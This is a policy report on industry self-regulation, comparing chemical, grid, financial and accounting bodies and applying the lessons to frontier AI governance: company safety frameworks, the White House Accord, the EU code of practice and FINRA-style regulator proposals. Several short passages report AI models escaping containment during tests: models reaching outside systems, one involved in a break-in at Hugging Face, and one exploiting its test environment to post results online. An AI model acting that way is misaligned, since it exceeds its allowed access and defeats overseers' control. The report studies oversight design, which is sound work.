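The chemical industry had a similar fear but lacked most of those supports. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people polled did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, adopted a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

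The program had six codes with over 100 management practices, covering subjects such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. Companies had to keep reducing waste, for example, but chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently fell short, but never did so in the program's first decade.

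### Did Responsible Care reduce pollution?

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They could do this because federal law makes factories report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The comparison had four steps:

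1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the amount that a plant can spill before it must report an emergency. That limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
2. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.
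3. They averaged these gaps across each company's plants, giving more weight to plants with more production.
4. They tested whether members improved faster than non-members from one year to the next, after allowing for size, past performance, type of business and how well known the company was. For the last of these, they asked business students which names they recognized.

Suppose a plant releases two pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. After weighting, the arsenic counts as 2 and the alcohol as 1, so the plant scores 3. If similar plants normally score 2, this plant is dirtier than expected by 1, and it improves if that gap shrinks the next year.

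Members tended to be large and well known, and when the program began they polluted more than similar companies. Afterwards they improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a method that relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. It is therefore safer to conclude that membership had no visible benefit than that it did harm. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that had little to do with the program.

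King and Lenox suggest that a company with a poor record may join such a program because membership makes it look like everyone else. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) lists this among the main obstacles to self-regulation, along with companies that join and then make no effort. King and Lenox also distinguish a shared resource from a shared reputation. Fishermen who overfish will run out of fish, but a chemical company suffers from its pollution mainly if people find out and object. A trade association can therefore protect its members by improving their image instead of reducing their pollution.

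Later research complicates this result. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) covered a longer period and used a method designed to correct for differences between companies that join and those that don't. It estimated that the program raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. But their paper *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction, although a different method gave an effect less than a quarter as large.

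Both findings could be right, because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant and stop production, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on neighbors. Self-regulation may work better when members mainly need to learn from one another than when they must give up money to benefit others. INPO would fit this pattern, since a nuclear plant that runs safely tends to run more of the time.

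King and Lenox thought the program needed "informed outsiders" who could check on members and impose penalties. From 2005 the trade association required members to get third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. These results weaken the case for relying on outside audits alone, but the certifiers mostly audited management systems and could not punish a company for polluting. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists third-party checks as only one feature of effective programs, alongside pressure from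 campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

### Making financial firms pay for one another

If shared fate is too weak in an industry, the law might strengthen it. Omarova (2011), in *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, made this argument about finance after the 2008 crisis. Existing self-regulatory bodies were doing too little about systemic risk, the danger that trouble at some firms brings down the financial system. Omarova wanted the whole industry to take responsibility for that risk, partly by insuring itself so that firms would pay for one another's failures. Nuclear plant owners already share the cost of a large accident in this way under the Price-Anderson Act.

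Schwarcz, in *Financial Industry Self-Regulation*, agreed that such insurance would make the industry bear a cost that it otherwise leaves to the government, but thought it would have to be international and should not be a "blanket substitute" for public protection. Zaring (2011), in *Fateful Bankers*, worried that established firms could use the system to keep out competitors. Zaring also doubted the comparison with industries in which public anger at one company spreads to the rest. The link between financial firms is insolvency, and a bank may well expect to profit from a rival's failure until it is in danger itself.

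### The power grid before and after 2005

US electricity companies set up the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968, after a huge blackout in the Northeast in 1965. NERC wrote rules for keeping the high-voltage grid running but could not enforce them. On August 14, 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut off power to an area with about 50 million people. The first lines to fail belonged to FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

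The Washington Times (2004) reported that investigators had linked at least seven violations of NERC's rules to the August 2003 blackout. In NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, investigators compared it with earlier failures, including those of 1965 and 1996, and found the same causes, such as power lines touching trees and operators without enough training. The industry's members had suffered such failures together for decades and knew the causes, but they still did not reliably follow their own rules.

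The task force called for mandatory rules with substantial penalties. According to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004), the task force also wanted NERC's funding to be independent of the companies NERC oversaw. Congress adopted most of these recommendations in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC, by then a corporation, to do the work.

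The U.S. Code now requires NERC to be independent of the companies that own and use the grid, and to spread its costs among electricity users. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a given subject, but it has no legal power to write one itself. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) approved 83 of the first 107 standards NERC proposed. FERC can also change NERC's penalties or bring its own case, and NERC must show every five years that it still deserves its role.

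Industry volunteers still draft NERC's standards, some of them for years, according to Power Magazine. A violation can cost up to $1 million a day, but NERC's sanctions had reached only about $47.8 million by the end of 2016, or roughly $5 million a year for the whole industry. Low penalties could mean that companies were complying or that NERC was enforcing the standards leniently.

It is hard to tell how much the change helped. A 2010 article publicized by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2010) noted that no similar outage had occurred when a company was in full compliance. That is weak evidence, because the rules had been enforceable for less than three years and investigators of a large blackout can usually find some violation. A critic in Public Utilities Fortnightly argued that mandatory standards have had "little measurable impact on reliability" and can prevent relatively few outages. General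 outage figures are also a poor test, because the federal standards do not cover local distribution lines, where many power cuts start.

After a freeze knocked out power plants in Texas in February 2011, NERC issued voluntary guidance on preparing plants for cold weather. A worse freeze in February 2021 cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, and FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards that August. FERC could have ordered NERC to write such a standard years earlier, but, like the SEC with the quoting convention, it did not use its power until after the damage.

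### Credit ratings with the force of law

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's judge how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the SEC began using their ratings in its rules on how much capital a brokerage must hold, and many other financial rules came to rely on them. A bond's rating could then determine whether a fund was allowed to buy it, or how much capital a bank had to hold against it.

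The SEC decided which agencies' ratings counted, but did little to supervise the agencies afterwards. The company selling a bond usually chose the agency and paid for the rating, so it could go to another agency if it expected a harsh one. In 2006, Congress gave the SEC power to register and inspect the agencies, but barred it from regulating their methods. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis.

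The rating agencies' record is stronger evidence for independent funding than FASB's history, because a single issuer could withhold its fee from an agency. The agencies' failure was partly honest error, since many investors and public officials also failed to foresee how far house prices would fall. The agencies published their ratings, but most investors could not check the thousands of loans behind each security. In 2010 Congress told regulators to remove ratings from their rules and gave the SEC more control over the agencies.

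### Who wins inside a private standard-setter?

Capture is an industry's gain at the public's expense, but companies also compete with one another for influence over private rules. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed more than 2,000 firms and conducted over 200 interviews to study the IASB, ISO and IEC. The last two together write about 85% of international standards for manufactured goods. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), they argue that the winners are those who learn early what the body plans to do and can then agree on a single position, and that a country's economic power does not decide the outcome.

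Büthe and Mattli argue that American organizations are effective in finance, so American interests usually prevail at the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), while European organizations are more effective in manufactured goods. They also found that governments play little part in the process. The IASB's change of October 2008 was an exception, because European governments got what they wanted within days.

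Their theory helps explain why open comment periods often disappoint. By the time a draft appears, well-organized companies may have been discussing it for months. Large utilities have a similar advantage in supplying NERC's volunteers, because they can spare an engineer for years of meetings and consumer groups usually cannot.

### Was FASB's vote of April 2009 capture?

Banks wanted relief from fair-value accounting, and Congress demanded it. Three weeks later, FASB voted to let banks keep part of a bond's fall in value out of profit. This does not clearly pass Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture, although it looks like capture.

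The test requires a clear definition of the public interest. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that legislative intent is one workable benchmark. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting board is meant to serve investors, so it is reasonable to ask whether the new rule gave them better information. FASB's two dissenters thought it did not, but the rule still showed both the losses from expected defaults and the losses from investors' nervousness. FASB and the IASB have kept a similar division for many bonds long after the panic ended, which they would have had little reason to do if it served only the banks.

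It is easy to show that FASB's rule shifted toward what banks wanted, and that the banks intended this. But the SEC had already called for better rules on the losses it covered, and members of Congress had their own reasons to worry about failing banks. The lobbying very likely made FASB act faster, but there is much less evidence that it led to a worse rule than FASB would otherwise have written.

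Carpenter and Moss also count regulation as captured only if it moves away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly", which a single vote cannot establish. They accept that a standard this high may miss some real capture.

### The limits of comparing cases

This report compares only seven bodies, but seven features that are each either present or absent can combine in 128 ways. Several features also tend to appear together. For example, the 2005 law gave NERC a public supervisor, independent funding and real penalties at once, so we cannot tell from its later record which of them mattered.

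Most of these bodies have also survived. The auditors' Public Oversight Board disbanded in 2002, but private regulators that collapsed sooner have left fewer records. The industries are unusual too. Jennifer Nash studied environmental codes that US trade associations wrote for their members and found that such codes appear in industries that people regard as unsafe or untrustworthy. Features that work in those industries might do little in industries that face less public distrust.

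Reform usually followed a disaster, which makes it look more effective than it was. King and Lenox found that the worst polluters improved fastest the next year, but note that this may be partly chance, because a plant that has an accidental release one year probably won't have another the next. Likewise, a grid will probably do better in the decade after its worst blackout, whatever Congress does. The Responsible Care studies largely avoid this problem by comparing thousands of plants over the same years, but King and Lenox warn that their research covers only one program in one industry.

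## Who writes the safety rules for frontier AI now?

As of December 2026, the companies that train frontier models still write most of the safety rules they follow in the United States. No federal law makes a developer test a model before releasing it, and no private body has the power over developers that FINRA has over brokers. A few states require developers to follow their own published rules. The European Union has gone further by making safety duties binding, but it relies on outside experts and private standards bodies for much of the detail.

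### Company safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards it will apply to a model that crosses one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would each publish a framework.

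These documents have changed what some companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. But Anthropic itself chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results.

A developer can also rewrite its framework. OpenAI's 2025 version lets the company relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic said it did so partly because competitors were pressing ahead without such a promise. Both changes loosen the rules when a rival is moving fast, which is when a company has most reason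 to skimp on safety.

The frameworks began as entrepreneurial private authority, though an unusual case, since each company's rules bind only that company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gave them legal force by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The act leaves the thresholds to each company, so California has in effect delegated the content of the rule. No public agency has to approve the text, and a company could comply with a weak framework. But the company must publish and justify any important change, which makes it harder to weaken a framework unnoticed.

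New York has enacted a similar law. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal proposals.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum, a nonprofit funded by its members, publishes guidance on subjects such as how to test a model for biological risks. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

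The Forum is a clear example of entrepreneurial private authority. As in INPO, competitors tell one another about dangers, but the Forum does not inspect or grade its members. A member that ignores its guidance risks little beyond the other members' disapproval.

### Voluntary testing and an unpublished framework

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when the office was called the AI Safety Institute. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. CAISI cannot block a release or require developers to submit models, and it has no rule-making power to delegate to them. Congress has never formally authorized the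 office, as FedScoop points out, so an administration that lost interest could close it.

The White House took a larger role in June 2026, when an executive order on advanced AI directed officials to develop a way for the government to review the most capable models. On August 4 they presented the result to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

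Nolan pieced together the main terms from press reports and people familiar with the process:

- A developer can volunteer a nearly finished model for review, for up to 30 days before release.
- Officials from across the administration carry out the review, instead of a single agency.
- The government holds the model in a secure environment, and the developer's own staff have limited access to it.
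- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside it.

One person familiar with the August briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be classified.

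The limit on staff access could matter because most proposals deal with the moment of release, but a company can use a powerful model internally for months before then. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected to the secrecy: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Their agreement about secrecy is more persuasive because they usually want opposite things from regulators. Thierer worries that a voluntary review becomes compulsory in practice if customers or officials distrust models that have not been through it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills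 yet*, similarly write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

If they are right, the government already has a good deal of control over releases. That control is public authority, even though only the large companies heard the terms. Secrecy makes it almost impossible to tell whether those companies influenced the terms, because outsiders cannot compare this framework's drafts with the final version.

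### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

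The Accord is two pages long, one of them for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments:

1. The company sets up internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking into other systems.
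2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way. The arrangement depends heavily on the first commitment, because the other three only involve checking controls that the company designed. If those controls don't cover a danger, an auditor could still truthfully report that they all work.

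The Accord creates no legal duty and sets no penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He also told reporters that the models are so complex that it was very hard for outsiders to get into them. Congress relied on a similar argument when it let brokers regulate one another in 1938, but it put the SEC in charge of them.

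The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still take action against a company that broke its promise, since it can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and a public commitment could be useful evidence. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the FTC.

The Accord is entrepreneurial private authority, because the government gave the companies no power that it could later take back. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If lawmakers do so, they will start from rules the industry helped to write.

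### The deadlines of December and January

The Accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, leads the task force.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
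| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but they help much less in judging whether it has done the work well. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also only "aim" to hold the board meeting on time, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

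The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Each company must hire its auditor by the end of December but has until the end of January to put its minimum standards in place. An auditor who starts promptly may therefore have no agreed standard for the first month, and will then apply one the company wrote.

The task force could eventually propose something firmer. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for its work. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". The 120 days end in mid-February, after the companies are due to have hired auditors and set internal standards.

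### Who sets the standards for the auditors?

The Accord does not define who may conduct an independent assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), whose company Schellman sells AI audits, argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks.

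Patrick Sullivan, whose firm A-LIGN also sells audits, makes a similar complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms could gain if new rules kept out cheaper competitors, so their views on who should qualify deserve some suspicion.

A developer that picks and pays its own auditor can hire a different one next time if it dislikes the result, as bond issuers could with credit-rating agencies. None of the four commitments, as Mascellino describes them, requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, so customers and researchers may be unable to tell a demanding audit from a lenient one.

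The companies could write the auditing standards themselves at their regular meetings, or the accounting profession could write them. Desai notes that the profession's body, the AICPA, has joined with a company called AIUC to offer a product that pairs an established type of audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The AICPA has the relevant experience, but it also represents the people who would sell the audits. After Enron, it lost the job of writing standards for audits of public companies to the PCAOB, which also inspects the auditors. AI auditors have no such inspector, and although CAISI or the task force could take on the role, neither has yet announced that it will.

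### The European Union's code of practice

The EU first drafted its AI Act to regulate particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the EU "scrambled to modify" the draft to cover generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Act therefore treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk uses, and different people write the detailed rules for each.

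Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2, 2025. Those with the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It leaves the details to a code of practice.

The European Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to draft the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners commented on successive drafts. The experts finished in July 2025, and the Commission and the member states then accepted the code as an adequate way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

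A company that stays out must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Act gave the Commission the power to enforce these duties from August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model from the European market.

This is a form of delegated authority. The Commission chose the authors, accepted their text and can replace it. The authors did not work for the developers, which sets them apart from the dealers on the NASD's Trading Committee.

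Companies still make much of the decision themselves. The code requires each signatory to write a safety framework, define its own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. California has similar requirements, but in Europe the developer must also send its framework and its assessment of each model to the AI Office. The AI Office can challenge a weak risk threshold if it has enough technical staff to recognize one.

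### CEN and CENELEC

For high-risk uses, the Act relies on harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. Their authority is also delegated, because the Commission requests each standard and decides whether to recognise it.

A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the AI standards, which cover subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. The standards do not yet replace the code of practice for frontier models, although the Act would allow a future standard to do so.

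National standards bodies send experts to the committee and cast the votes. Employers usually pay for the experts' time, which favors large companies. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. Their presence gives companies an early view of what the committee plans, the advantage Büthe and Mattli found so important in other standards bodies. The majority doesn't prove the standards favor business, because many people with the necessary knowledge work for companies and consultancies.

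The committee has also been slow. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules, in some cases until August 2028. JTC 21 has no formal power to delay a law, but its late standards were the main reason for the Commission's proposal.

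### Three bills for a public regulator

Proposals for a "FINRA for AI" would have a supervised private body write the rules. The three main bills in the US Congress would instead create a public regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
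| Who tests the models? | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What must a developer meet? | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Safety standards that the government sets |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The bill is still a discussion draft. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

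Private organizations would still have a large role under the other two bills. Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists as pending before a House committee. It would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and license the private verifiers, which would hold delegated authority to judge developers. The Accord leaves open who would decide which verifiers qualify. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

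AI companies have offered Congress their own plans. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, the day after the executive order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyzes the blueprint provision by provision, including its reliance on private assessors. In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release.

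A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wants to keep companies from writing the safety rules for frontier AI. In a September letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026) published, it asked Congress to have the government set binding standards and to require independent audits.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, the same day the task force and the companies agreed on their deadlines. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump opposes new federal AI legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

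## What would a FINRA-style body for frontier AI look like?

Four proposals for a "FINRA for AI", a private regulator supervised by a federal agency, appeared between April and July 2026. One reached the White House, but by early December the administration had not announced such a body.

### Four proposals in four months

The first came from Mark Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, which he wrote as a student at Harvard Law School. A company that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later and may lose customers and investors to rivals that test less. Thomas wanted to bind all the companies to the same rules so that careful ones would not be at a disadvantage. Under his plan, Congress would create a supervising agency, which would recognize the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing nonprofit, as the industry's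 regulator.

Google followed in June with *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a white paper that links to Thomas's article and proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. A FARO would eventually set safety standards, but it would start with procedural audits, in which an outside auditor checks once a year whether a company has followed its own safety framework. Walker's (2026) announcement of the paper, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, called the audits voluntary. In this first phase, a FARO would add little except the audits to California's law, which already requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

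Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, put more weight on testing in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14. His standards body would test models for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

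The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes this as a main feature of the plan. Competitors who agreed to slow down would need protection from antitrust law.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Support from the companies that would be members makes the plan easier to carry out, but it doesn't show that the rules would be strict.

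### What became of the Bessent plan?

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan and President Trump had not yet seen it, according to Claims Journal's reprint of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

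The plan was partly a response to complaints about improvised restrictions. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had changed its Sol model at the government's request. Wall Street firms, which worried about AI-assisted hacking, would also have helped set the standards. The plan did not settle who would pay for the regulator or which tests it would run. It was also unclear how the SEC would oversee companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not sold shares to the public.

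The design may have changed by September. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) described Treasury's version as answering to a Treasury official. That same week, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On September 22, Gold and Talcott (2026) reported in *Bessent eyed for Trump’s ‘AI czar’* that Bessent was a candidate to run AI policy.

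A week later, Trump signed the White House Accord. The administration has since focused on carrying it out, though its AI task force could still recommend a FINRA-style body.

### The three published designs

Thomas published a fuller version of his plan on July 30, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). It is much more specific than the others, as the seven questions about control make plain:

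| Question | Thomas | Google | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the rules? | The body's technical staff, with experts on loan from developers | The FARO, working with federal experts | The body, at first in consultation with developers |
| Who can veto or rewrite them? | A supervising agency | A federal agency | Federal overseers, with no details of their powers |
| Who sits on the board? | A majority of independent governors | Independent and industry directors, in unstated proportions | Members include independent technical experts and open-source representatives |
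| Who pays? | Computing providers, through a levy | Industry | Mostly industry |
| What is the sanction? | Extra tests or monitoring from the body; large fines and suspensions from the agency | Not specified | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails |
| What is published? | Proposed rules, for public comment | Companies' safety frameworks; audit reports stay confidential | Developers' technical descriptions of their models, as a recommended practice |
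| Who hears appeals? | The board, the agency, then a federal court | Not specified | Not specified |

### Who would have to join, and who would supervise?

Under Thomas's plan, a developer must join if it maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for its strictest duties, and only a handful of models on the market met Thomas's threshold in July. Training operations are easy to count but only roughly indicate what a model can do, so Thomas expects the supervising agency to replace the number with a test of capabilities. The agency could also designate as covered any company that had clearly arranged its affairs to avoid membership.

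Thomas gives these decisions to the agency because members could otherwise draw the boundary to suit themselves. Google would also start from 10²⁶, but either the FARO or NIST, the federal standards institute, would write the replacement. Hassabis would let the body itself define frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks. Thomas's arrangement looks safer, because the boundary determines who bears the costs and who gets a vote.

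He considers several possible supervisors and finds fault with all of them. The SEC has the most experience with self-regulatory organizations, but it lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological weapons. In April he wanted a new agency, but he now thinks that would be the hardest option to get through Congress. He would instead build the supervisor from the part of CAISI that tests models before release, keeping it in the Commerce Department but separating it from NIST.

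He concedes that Commerce tends to favor industry. But he expects any supervisor to follow the party in power, since the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies. CAISI is also a shaky foundation because its director resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reported a belief that it had lost influence in power struggles within the administration.

### A board that a president cannot dismiss

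Thomas relies on the board to keep the body independent. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three and serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. In April he had proposed a seat for every member company. He now proposes that the companies elect the industry governors together, which would make it harder for one company to push through a rule that mainly helps itself.

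A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor. The candidate would need the support of most industry governors and most of the sitting independent ones, and the supervisor could veto the appointment.

Thomas wants governors whom both sides respect, but this procedure would let industry governors block any independent candidate they disliked. A candidate with a record of criticizing AI companies might never reach the board, even though independents would hold the majority. At FINRA, by contrast, the board as a whole appoints the public governors.

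### Ordering a rule by a deadline

A private regulator can save itself trouble by writing one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stopping. To prevent this, Thomas combines FERC's power to order a standard with the SEC's power to write one itself:

1. The supervisor asks for a rule on a particular subject, and a deadline in the statute starts to run.
2. The body's technical staff draft the rule, and its board votes on it.
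3. The supervisor approves the rule or sends it back.
4. If the body has not responded adequately by the deadline, the supervisor imposes a rule of its own.

For example, OpenAI disclosed in July that an unreleased model had spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its closed test environment so it could post a result online. A supervisor could respond by ordering a rule on how companies contain models during internal tests. Neither Google nor Hassabis proposes giving a supervisor that power.

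The same power would let a hostile administration rewrite the rules. Thomas would therefore limit the supervisor to subjects listed in the statute, require it to take public comment and give written reasons, and let the courts settle disputes.

### Examinations and penalties

Examiners would check how a developer chooses its data, trains its models and monitors them after release. They would work separately from the people who design the tests. Models that a company uses only internally would also have to pass the tests. This would close a gap in the administration's voluntary review and in Hassabis's plan, which both center on release.

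In April, Thomas wanted the private body itself to suspend a model and fine its developer if the developer released it without completing the required tests. In the July version, the body would mostly examine companies and impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests for a borderline model. The supervisor would suspend released models and impose large fines.

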